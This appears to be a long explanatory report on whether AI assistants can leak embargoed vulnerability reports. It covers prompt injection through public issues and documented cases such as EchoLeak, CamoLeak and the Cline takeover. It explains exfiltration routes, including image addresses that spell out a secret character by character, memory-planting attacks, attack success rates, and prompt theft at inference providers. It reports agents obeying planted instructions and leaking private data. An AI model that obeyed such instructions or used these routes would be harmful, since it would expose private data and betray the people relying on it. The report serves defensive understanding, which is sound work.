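Yes, they can. In 2025 a researcher planted hidden text on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code and issues, and got GitHub's own assistant to reveal a private description of an undisclosed vulnerability. The best current models resist almost every attempt of this kind, but a stranger can try many times, and the embargo ends if one attempt succeeds.

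The method is prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to question the assistant, only get it to read a text that contains instructions.

### From a public issue to a leak

In the parsing library example, the attack could go like this:

1. A stranger files a public issue that looks like an ordinary bug report. It contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it, placed where the website doesn't display it to people.
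2. The assistant opens the issue as part of its normal work. The surrounding software adds the full text to the model's context, including the hidden part.
3. The model follows the instruction and opens the newest entries in the private tracker, which it has permission to read.
4. The assistant sends what it found to a place the stranger can see.

Ordinary access controls don't block these actions because the coordinator has permitted all of them. A careless reply usually reveals only a hint, but hidden instructions can make the assistant leak the report, the patch and the exploit file word for word, which is grade 9 on the list of hints.

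Developers train models to treat the text that tools return as information, not as orders. This distinction is unusually hard to apply to bug reports, because they legitimately include instructions, such as which command to run or which file to open to reproduce a crash. An assistant that ignored them all would be useless for checking bugs, so it has to judge which ones serve the coordinator's purpose.

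Embargoed information can leak in several ways. Some of them use web addresses, which can carry text as well as a destination. When someone opens such an address, whoever runs the server receives that text.

| Exit | What the assistant does | What the project might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment or code change | Posts the secret on the project's own pages | The post itself, perhaps too late |
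| Link | Writes a link with the secret in its address, which a person then clicks | A strange-looking link |
| Image | Writes the address of an image, which the reader's browser loads automatically | Possibly nothing, if the image is tiny |
| Web request | Opens an address or runs a search containing the secret | An entry in the assistant's log |

With the last two, the coordinator may receive a perfectly normal answer about the bug and never learn that anything else happened.

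### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

An assistant that handles vulnerability reports has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all by design. It needs the private tracker to recognise duplicates and help with fixes. The reports are untrusted because the reporting channel accepts text from strangers. The assistant also needs some way to answer reporters or look things up.

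Anyone can send a private report, so keeping the assistant away from public issues doesn't remove the untrusted content. An attacker could submit an invented vulnerability with instructions inside it, and an assistant working only in the private tracker would read it alongside the genuine ones. A project could limit the assistant to reports from people it already knows, but reports of severe flaws often come from someone new.

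The project has more control over how information can leave. It could let the assistant draft replies and have the coordinator post them. That blocks the most obvious route, but information may still leak through searches, if the assistant can run them, or through an image in the draft, which the coordinator's browser may load before the coordinator has read it.

Theft is possible under Willison's conditions, but they don't establish how likely it is, because a model may ignore the planted instruction. Designs such as CaMeL use ordinary software to limit what untrusted text can influence, so they don't rely on the model ignoring the instruction.

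### What researchers have demonstrated

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an assistant can leak data without the victim doing anything unusual. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described an attack in which an outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal material and put some of that material into an image address. The employee's browser would then send the data out when it loaded the image.

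Microsoft had a filter to detect injected instructions and another to remove outside links, and the researchers got past both. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, could expose anything Copilot had in its context. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before publication and said no customers had been affected.

A demonstration in May 2025 was much closer to the parsing library example. Invariant Labs, another security firm, tested GitHub's agent connector, software that lets an AI agent read and change projects on GitHub. The researchers planted instructions in a public project's issue, then asked an agent running Claude Opus 4 to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the same user's private projects, and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The published information included the names of private projects, the user's salary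 and their plans to move abroad.

Invariant pointed out that the connector had worked as designed, so GitHub had no faulty code to correct. It recommended limiting an agent to one project per session. GitHub later added an optional lockdown mode, which hides public content written by people who don't have permission to change the project. However, an assistant that watches for duplicate reports needs to read those people's issues.

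A user who reviewed each action by hand could also have stopped the leak. The desktop program in the demonstration asks for approval by default, but Invariant noted that many users allow everything in advance. Products have since moved further away from manual approval. Willison notes that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software makes most approval decisions for the user, became the default on three of Anthropic's paid plans in 2026.

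In the CamoLeak demonstration, published in October 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security hid instructions in the description of a proposed code change. When someone with access to private projects asked GitHub Copilot Chat about the change, the assistant followed the hidden instructions and searched those projects with that person's permissions. Mayraz obtained access keys and the contents of a private issue describing an undisclosed, unpatched vulnerability.

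GitHub's pages load images only through GitHub's own relay and only from addresses that GitHub has approved, which should have stopped the data from leaving. Mayraz got around this by preparing a separate approved image for each character, so that the order in which the victim's browser requested the images spelled out the secret. GitHub responded by switching off images in Copilot Chat in August 2025.

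That fix blocked one route for sending data out, as Microsoft's filter for outside links was meant to do. The model still tended to follow planted instructions, so an attacker who found another route could try again. Within weeks of the CamoLeak report, the security firm PromptArmor used a different route in Google's Antigravity coding tool. As Willison describes it, instructions in tiny print on a web page led Google's Gemini model to collect passwords and code from a user's workspace, then send them out by opening a malicious site.

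In February 2026, Orca Security described a similar attack on Codespaces, an online workspace that developers can open directly from an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. Copilot automatically received the issue's text as its starting instruction, so hidden text in the issue could make it leak a token that controlled the whole project. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, fixed the flaw.

Attacks can still succeed against newer models. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026), a pseudonymous researcher, asked Claude Fable 5 to summarise a project that contained only a simple introductory file. In some of the ten trials, the agent ran untrusted code without asking. In two it inspected the code more carefully and refused, and in four the attempt triggered safety filters. The previous model, Opus 4.8, ran the code more reliably. This attack didn't target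 private reports, but code running under a coordinator's account can usually read whatever the coordinator can.

### An attack in real use

Attackers have also used this method outside demonstrations. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an AI assistant that automatically sorted new issues, which anyone could file. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could take over the assistant by putting instructions in an issue's title. From there, the attacker could reach the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline.

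Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, got no useful answer, and published the details on 9 February. Cline quickly removed the assistant from its issue tracker but failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. About 4,000 people downloaded the altered version in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Khan says another person found the test attack and used it against Cline.

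The attacker took publishing credentials rather than an embargoed report, but got in through an ordinary public issue that Cline's assistant read. That assistant's job was to sort issues, as the parsing library's assistant does. If Cline's assistant had been able to read private vulnerability reports, the same takeover could have exposed them.

None of the other cases above involved a known theft by an attacker, but a theft could go unnoticed. If an attacker stole a report through an image request, the project might see only that someone else had found the flaw. As the PHP and SharePoint cases showed, investigators can rarely tell a leak from rediscovery by comparing dates.

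### How often attacks succeed

AI companies now publish attack success rates, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. The rates depend heavily on how many attempts the test allows and what the agent is doing.

The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6 and by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except those for GPT-6 Sol, which Cross reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Gray Swan is an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

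| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | up to 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | up to 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker adapts | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacker adapts | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
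| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | average per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, safeguards on | up to 15 | 8.5% |

These numbers can't be used to rank the two companies because each used its own attacks and tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that the numbers also don't measure the chance of a real breach. Every attempt in these tests came from a person or program trying to succeed, whereas an average public issue contains no attack.

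The same model can be very safe in one setting and unsafe in another, as the first three rows show. The parsing library's assistant falls somewhere between those settings. It works mostly with text, as a coding agent does, but it also reads web pages and has more ways to send data out than a restricted coding environment.

Models have quickly become better at resisting hidden instructions. OpenAI also tested whether agents would obey instructions they came across on a simulated message board while doing another task. Some of these instructions encouraged the agent to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had the lowest attack success rate up to then on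 a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark.

A public challenge that Willison described in 2026 is the strongest outside evidence in the assistants' favour. People sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The only special protection in its prompt was a short set of rules against revealing credentials, changing its own files, running commands or sending data out because of anything in an email. If each email had independently had a 0.05% chance of working, the chance of all 6,000 failing would have been about 5%.

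Yet 17.8% of first attempts succeeded against the same model when it operated a computer through its screen. The secret in the challenge was also easy to describe in a rule because it was in a named file. Information about a vulnerability is harder to protect this way, since an attacker could inject a request for a summary of the week's bug fixes without mentioning secrets or security.

A newer model isn't always safer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to make a model drop its safety rules, and only partly fixed the problem. Jailbreaks differ from prompt injection, but a project shouldn't assume that earlier test results still hold after its provider changes the model.

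### Why fixed tests overstate safety

A fixed test uses attacks written earlier, often against a different model. Real attackers can study the defence first and change their approach when it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured how well 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks withstood this kind of adaptive attack. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

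The researchers then attacked each defence using a program that proposed an attack, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to improve the next one. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 people, who eventually broke every defence they faced. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters that screen text for attacks, so the weakness wasn't limited to one approach.

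Those attackers knew how each defence worked and could try many times. A stranger on an issue tracker might lack both advantages, and may get no response when an attempt fails. But open-source projects often publish the settings and instructions of the assistants that sort their issues, as Cline did, so an attacker can build a close copy of the assistant and practise on it privately.

AI companies have started using attackers that learn in their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that succeeded in 84% of injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Human testing alone would therefore have underestimated how often a better attacker could succeed. OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, which is probably a large part of why GPT-6 Astra resists injections so well.

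OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red's attacks, so its lowest attack success rates come from the kind of attacker the models trained against. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of those attacks fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level, while the rate for Gray Swan's attacks fell only to about a third. The two tests count attempts differently, but when Gray Swan's figures are converted to a rate per attempt, that rate still falls only to between a third and a quarter. The training seems to have helped against unfamiliar attacks too, though much less than against GPT-Red's.

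Gray Swan's test used a fixed collection of 1,810 attacks from earlier contests. Those attacks were probably stronger than most that a project would see, but nobody had designed them for GPT-6 Astra. A capable attacker who designed attacks specifically for that model might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

### When one success is enough

Keeping a report under embargo leaves no room for error, because once a stranger has it, the project can't take it back, however many earlier attacks failed. A spam filter that stops 99.79% of spam, by contrast, is excellent because the few messages that get through do little harm.

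The formula for repeated attempts shows how a low success rate adds up. The 0.21% row uses the average success rate of OpenAI's attacks on GPT-6 Astra. The 0.59% row uses the rate per attempt that would produce the model's 8.5% result in Gray Swan's test. Both rows assume that attempts succeed independently of each other.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 330 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
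| 0.21% | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| 0.59% | 8.5% | 45% | 86% |

Filing an issue is free, so 100 attempts is not many. One issue can also amount to several attempts, since the assistant may reread it whenever it looks for duplicates. To keep the chance of a leak below 1% over 100 independent attempts, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, roughly a twentieth of GPT-6 Astra's rate on OpenAI's own attacks.

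Repeated attempts don't have independent chances of success, which helps a project with a well-built assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 was attacked through a computer screen, about a fifth of scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If each attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about 86% of scenarios within ten attempts and in practically all within 200. Some combinations of task and attack are therefore much safer than average, but a coordinator can't easily know in advance whether the project's assistant will face one of them.

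An attacker who wants any valuable flaw, rather than one in a particular library, can spread the attempts across many projects. Suppose 100 projects each run an assistant that is as easy to attack as the average scenario in Gray Swan's test. An attacker who made 15 attempts on each project would succeed against 8.5 of them on average. That average would be the same even if the projects' results were correlated, as they might well be if the projects used the same model.

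The attack can work only if the project has an embargoed report at the time and the assistant can both read it and send information out. Filing hundreds of odd issues would also make maintainers suspicious, and the text of a failed attack stays on the tracker as evidence. However, a successful injection may not have to leak the report immediately, because it can plant a note in the assistant's memory that takes effect later.

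Despite the failed email challenge and the progress of recent models, Willison still advises against using such systems where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. A leak of embargoed information can't be reversed. For the parsing library, it is safer to let the assistant compare new issues with the private tracker only in a session that has no way to send data out, and to have the coordinator read its findings as plain text, with no links or images that could load.

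## Can an assistant's memory carry a secret into another conversation?

Keeping the private tracker in a session that can't send data out protects the report only if nothing from that session reaches a later session that can send data out. Assistant memory exists to carry information between sessions, so a note from private work can appear in a later session whenever it seems useful, even if nobody attacks the assistant or asks for a secret.

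### Four kinds of memory

Products use the word "memory" for several things, which differ in who can bring the information back.

| Kind | What it holds | When it comes back | Who can bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved notes about a user | Short facts that the model picks out of conversations | When they seem relevant, in any later conversation | The same user, often without noticing |
| Searchable past conversations | The text of earlier chats | When the user mentions an earlier chat, or the product looks for background | The same user |
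| Shared document store | Files, tickets and emails that people add or connect | When a request resembles a document | Anyone whose assistant can search the store |
| Records that a team's agents share | Everyone's past requests and how the agent handled them | When a new task resembles an old one | Anyone who can give the agent a task |

Saved notes are easy to overlook because the model can write them without being told to. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a project deadline that has moved to September as its example of a useful note. If a project is under embargo, that deadline may be the confidential release date.

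The limits on what Claude saves mostly concern personal matters. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't save information about health, religion or politics by default, and never saves government ID or financial account numbers. Neither list includes vulnerabilities, and Claude does remember project details and ongoing work.

In the parsing library example, the coordinator finishes the patch in a private chat on day three. The assistant saves a note that the coordinator is adding a length check to the file reader for the release on day 14. On day six, the coordinator opens a new chat and asks for a public post about the project's plans. The assistant writes in the draft that the next release will check lengths more strictly in the file reader, which is a grade 5 hint. The coordinator may overlook the sentence because they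 know it is true.

A team's agent can leak the same fact to a colleague. On day eight, a contributor outside the embargo asks whether there is anything to know before changing the file reader. The agent finds its record of the patch and advises waiting because a length check is coming, which would be good advice about any ordinary change.

A note can also reach a search company. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search.

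### How models use saved notes

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models share the right remembered facts with the right people. It used 10 invented people, each with about 147 facts on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble, and about 45 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. On average, a task required sharing about seven of the facts and withholding about 84. GPT-5 labelled the facts for each task by answering as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed.

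The models received all the facts about a person with every task and wrote each message five times. A fact counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

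Leaks accumulated with use. When GPT-5 wrote each message once, it had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Writing each message five times raised the total to 25.1%. The total can only rise because a leaked fact stays leaked, but breaking an embargo can't be undone either. Some facts were much more likely to leak than others. If every fact had the same independent 9.6% chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would have leaked about 40% of them (1 − 0.904^5).

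GPT-5 often chose the right subject but included too much about it. It gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14.3% of the financial facts the office shouldn't have had. An assistant could easily make the same mistake in a public post about the parsing library, because the embargoed fix is part of the same subject as the rest of the post.

GPT-5 leaked steadily more as it was given more facts that didn't belong in the messages. Asking it to be discreet reduced the leaks but also made it leave out necessary facts. Reasoning before answering worked better in a Qwen3 model, reducing leaks with almost no loss of useful content. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test and found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging which memories to share.

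The models in the CIMemories table are now old and had no tools. But the test was lenient in that it counted a leak only if the message stated the whole fact.

### Notes that reveal more together

An assistant can also reveal a secret that no single note in its memory contains. For *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 invented histories in which a sensitive fact could be inferred from several conversations together but not from any one of them alone. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A third session includes a public directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic.

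The assistant then did an ordinary task that didn't require the secret. It had been told not to volunteer unnecessary private facts, but in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used, it stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts. With every past session in its context, the figure was 22.9%. These results come from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so they are a poor guide to how often a leading model would do this.

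For the parsing library, the separate notes might record that the coordinator spent the week on the file reader, that the next release is scheduled for an unusual day, and that distributors are testing it. A coordinator who reviewed the notes one by one might see no reason to delete any.

### When a team shares one memory

An agent that serves a whole team has to check who is asking as well as what is relevant. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, and 2,218 questions from people with different access rights. The agent is given each person's identity and the access rules.

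In the office histories, which involve about 18 people each, GPT-5.4 with the full history in its context correctly answered 89.6% of legitimate questions. But it failed on 33.9% of the questions that required a refusal or a partial answer, either by leaking or by not withholding as it should. When the search for relevant records considered the person's rights, failures fell to 19.9%, but correct answers also fell, to 76.0%. With the full history, DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.4, failing on 19.3% of the questions that required withholding and correctly answering 90.3% of legitimate questions.

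In a closer analysis of the hospital histories, using the older GPT-4o-mini, many of the failures came from indirect questions rather than direct requests for secrets. The contributor's question about the file reader would be indirect, since it is reasonable and comes from someone who works on the project.

Someone who wants the records can also ask the assistant for them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack on two agents built on GPT-4o, one for hospital records and one for online shopping. Each had stored 200 past requests and looked up the three or four most similar ones as examples for every new task. The researchers asked the agents to output those examples in a form that suited each agent's work, such as typing them into the shop's search box. With 30 prompts, they obtained 50 requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

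The attack obtained 31 records when the hospital agent's memory held 50, and 59 when it held 500, so it took more records from the larger memory but a much smaller share. The smaller share does little to protect embargoed information, because an attacker may want only one record and can word the question to resemble it.

Both agents mixed all their users' records, and the researchers note that keeping each user's records separate would limit the damage. Many products already do this. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents an attack that works despite strict separation if the attacker controls a tool that the victim's agent uses. The tool's replies leave an instruction in the agent's memory and steer the agent toward stored records. The attack obtained 80.0% of the records when the victim could trigger it without limit, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. A project that connects its assistant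 to an outside issue-search tool would therefore also be trusting that tool's operator.

### Notes that an attacker plants

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous when the assistant can save what it reads. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks in which a planted instruction stays in memory through many routine sessions until the user mentions something sensitive, then causes the assistant to send that information out. Security researchers have demonstrated lasting attacks of this kind on ChatGPT and Gemini.

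An attacker could use a public issue to plant such a note months before anyone finds the flaw. The note would remain even if the issue were closed or deleted, and it could take effect again during the next embargo.

A coordinator can look for such notes by reading the assistant's saved memory before each embargo, if the product shows all of it. ChatGPT's summary of its memory doesn't, because OpenAI designed it as an overview that may leave out details. It is safer to keep the assistant from saving anything while it reads text from strangers.

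### What the settings do

The main products let users limit memory, but some settings do less than users might expect from their names. The table describes Claude as of late November 2026 and ChatGPT as of late October.

| What the coordinator wants | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| One chat that leaves no notes | Switch memory off before the first message; other chats can still find this one by searching | Use a temporary chat, which still reads old notes unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" |
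| Notes that stay inside one project | Switch off "Use account memory" for the project; otherwise its notes can surface elsewhere | Choose project-only memory |
| Removal of what a chat revealed | Delete the chat and the notes separately | Delete the chat, the saved memory and any other copies, such as files |

If a coordinator switches memory off for one Claude chat (see the first row), Claude stops saving notes from it, but the chat stays in the history, and a later conversation can retrieve the embargoed text. An incognito chat avoids both problems because Claude doesn't save notes from it or find it in later searches.

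ChatGPT's project-only memory fits an embargo well. When the feature appeared in 2025, Willison's *ChatGPT release notes* quoted OpenAI's promise that nothing from the project carries into chats outside it, and that saved memories from outside don't shape answers inside it. Other people in a shared project can still ask about the embargoed information, so the project's membership has to match the embargo's.

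Users of Google's Gemini can read, edit and delete the facts they have asked it to save, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A separate setting, on by default for adults, keeps their activity. Even with that setting off, Google keeps conversations for up to 72 hours. The fact that a provider stores text does not necessarily mean that its assistant can recall it.

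These rules change quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic deleted every member's notes as soon as an organisation's owner switched memory off. By November, switching memory off kept the notes, which could be used again if an owner switched it back on, and members couldn't delete them while it was off. Memory is also now on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October, whereas in August it was off by default for all members. A project that wrote its embargo instructions in August could be relying on a deletion that no longer happens.

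### Why deleting a chat may not delete the secret

A saved note is a new record that the model writes from a conversation. Deleting the conversation removes the original text, but the note stays unless the software also finds and deletes it. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn users about this.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* by hiding random codes in chat histories. When they deleted the original text but kept the system's summaries, they could still recover the code in about 20% of cases, the same as when they deleted nothing. Deleting or rewriting the summaries as well reduced that to zero.

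The deletion test covered only 50 histories per setting, and summaries can easily omit random codes. A description of a flaw is more likely to remain, because summaries are meant to keep a conversation's main subject.

Software can find such notes if it records which conversations each one came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested this by removing every summary that drew on a deleted record and rebuilding it from the records that remained. A model then recovered none of the deleted information. But the summaries copied text directly and had complete records of their sources, which makes removing the information much easier than with paraphrased notes.

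Deleting a secret and every copy of it can still leave enough information to work it out. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing 456 secrets in long invented conversations, along with everyday messages that together implied each secret without stating it. After the researchers deleted every statement of a secret and everything derived from those statements, models given the remaining evidence still identified 85% to 99% of the secrets in a multiple-choice test. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a model from 20 candidates, left 39% to 76% recoverable.

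The researchers designed those conversations to contain enough evidence and gave the model all of it. When an assistant had to find the evidence itself in a store of individual messages, it identified only 8% to 11% of the secrets after the extra deletions. A better search could find more, so an assistant's failure to answer a test question doesn't prove that the secret is gone from its memory.

### A secret that expires

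An embargoed flaw needs protection only until the release, unlike a diagnosis, which may stay private for life. Memory therefore has to be contained for days or weeks, and a shorter embargo leaves fewer conversations in which a note can surface. Suppose the assistant does five public tasks a day and each has an independent 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of revealing the note. The chance of a leak is about 7% over a 14-day embargo (1 − 0.999^70) and about 36% over 90 days.

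Short embargoes also make deletion less useful. After a user turns off ChatGPT's memory of past chats, OpenAI may take up to 30 days to delete what it learned from them, but the longest embargo on linux-distros is 14 days. A coordinator who notices the problem on day three can't count on the deletion finishing before the release. Starting the work in a chat that saves nothing, or in a closed project that only people inside the embargo can use, is more dependable.

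The end of an embargo doesn't always make an assistant's notes safe to share. If a project always has some report under embargo, its assistant's memory is never safe to share. Notes about a fixed flaw may point to a similar one that is still secret, just as Copy Fail pointed to the flaws Kim found in related Linux code. And if the release date moves, someone has to correct the note that records it.

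## What happens to embargoed information once it reaches an AI provider?

A company that handles a request to an AI model can usually read everything in it. Most of the known leaks of 2026 happened at companies that host or resell other developers' models. Researchers found intruders inside three of these companies, and some of the stolen requests had included an instruction not to store the text.

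Coordinators also worry that an AI company will train a model on an embargoed report and the model will then reveal the flaw to other users. This is unlikely to happen before a short embargo ends, but it is more likely during a 90-day embargo.

### The path of a request

Encryption protects a private report as it travels between computers, but each computer that has to act on the request decrypts the report. The text is also readable where the model runs, unless the provider uses specially sealed hardware.

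The shortest path goes straight from the assistant's software to the company that made the model, but many paths are longer. A router accepts requests through one connection and forwards them to any of several inference providers. A reseller sells access to a model that someone else runs, and may forward the request again.

| Stop | What happens to the private report | Who could read it there |
|---|---|---|
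| The assistant's software | It sends the report and may keep a history | Project members, and the software's maker if it stores the history |
| Router | It picks a provider and forwards the request | The router's staff, or an intruder |
| Reseller | It forwards the request to its own supplier | The seller, who may be one person at home |
| Provider's entry point | Software checks the account and screens the text | Security staff, or an intruder copying the traffic |
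| Model server | The text stays in memory while the model answers | Anyone who controls the server |
| Stored logs | The provider keeps the text for anything from hours to years | Staff investigating faults or abuse, lawyers with a court order, or an intruder |
| Review and training | People may check samples, and a later model may learn from them | Reviewers, and possibly users of the later model |

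An agent normally resends its context at every step, because the model needs a record of the earlier steps. Over a 40-step task, the agent can therefore send the same report 40 times, and a router may send the copies to different providers.

### Two million planted secrets

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports the largest public test of this path. HD Moore created Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing computer defences. He is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company that sells threat detection and incident response and has a commercial interest in customers worrying about their suppliers.

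Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained canary tokens, unique fake secrets whose use reveals a leak. Some were web addresses that appeared nowhere else. Others were working keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where Dragos could log every attempt to use them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could match each attempt to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

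The team also traced the routes by including image addresses that pointed to its own servers, so any system that loaded an image revealed its location. It sent slightly faulty requests too, and used the error messages to trace the routes, because each router wrapped its own message around the one from the next company. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

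Attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July, about four months before Dragos published. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), Dragos is almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests.

In the largest theft, in late October, the thief took a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider, and the thief obtained every request sent during a few short periods. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic at the provider's entry point.

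The thief tested some keys within hours, then searched the accounts for files and passwords and tried to add new users to keep access. Secrets sent to two providers turned up together on one rented server, so one attacker seems to have been inside both providers at once.

In the other two breaches, some stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention, which means the provider promises not to store the text of requests and answers. Moore said that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". If Dragos is right about where the thief got in during the largest theft, the provider's storage settings would have made no difference there either, because the thief copied requests as they arrived.

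Some of the other readers were sellers on a marketplace for AI access, who didn't have to break in. They listed models at the lowest price, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them into Dragos's test servers by hand. The same computer later tried several of the AWS keys. One of those keys had passed through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

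A seller can change a request as well as read it. Dragos found one that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of text) to every prompt. A dishonest seller could use this method for prompt injection, adding instructions the project never sees.

A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the planted addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. The same thing happened when requests went through US companies that resell the laboratory's models. On another cloud service, a program tried to copy private code repositories, but only those mentioned in prompts for that laboratory's models. An embargoed fix is often kept in such a repository, and a report may link to it.

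### What the providers have confirmed

Several companies have since published notices, which makes the study more credible than if it rested on Dragos's word alone. The table draws on KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026) for Together AI, Phala and Novita, and on *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) for StreamLake and MiniMax. The last row comes from NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), which describes an intrusion that nobody has publicly tied to the Dragos study.

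| Company | What it reports | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Someone downloaded stored samples of customers' prompts | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that lacked its full protections, and could read requests | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error may have let third parties read or keep requests | Some requests for MiniMax models |
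| StreamLake | A configuration error may have let third parties read or keep requests | Two MiniMax services, before 22 October |
| MiniMax | Its security monitoring extracted web addresses from forwarded requests and opened some | Included requests marked for zero data retention |
| NEAR AI | An intruder used a vulnerability in SGLang, open-source software for running models | Requests on one server on 8 November, including those in its confidential mode |

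Together AI's leak began when a coding agent working on one of the company's public repositories published a credential there, according to Faisal (2026) in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*. The credential opened a private store of prompts that Together had collected for software testing. The stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted, so Together is probably one of Dragos's three providers.

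Even if a project controls its own assistant, a mistake by its provider's assistant could therefore expose a report. Together has since tightened its rules for coding agents and made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

OpenRouter, a large router whose customers had used some of the affected providers, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models) and notified all customers who might be affected. It withdrew some of the labels as a precaution. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run its own ongoing tests, checking where providers forward requests, and asking for validation before it restores any label. It found no breach of its own systems.

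OpenRouter hasn't named the three companies it removed, and nobody has confirmed that they are the three that had intruders. A coordinator who used OpenRouter during those months would have to rely on OpenRouter's notification or on notices from the providers.

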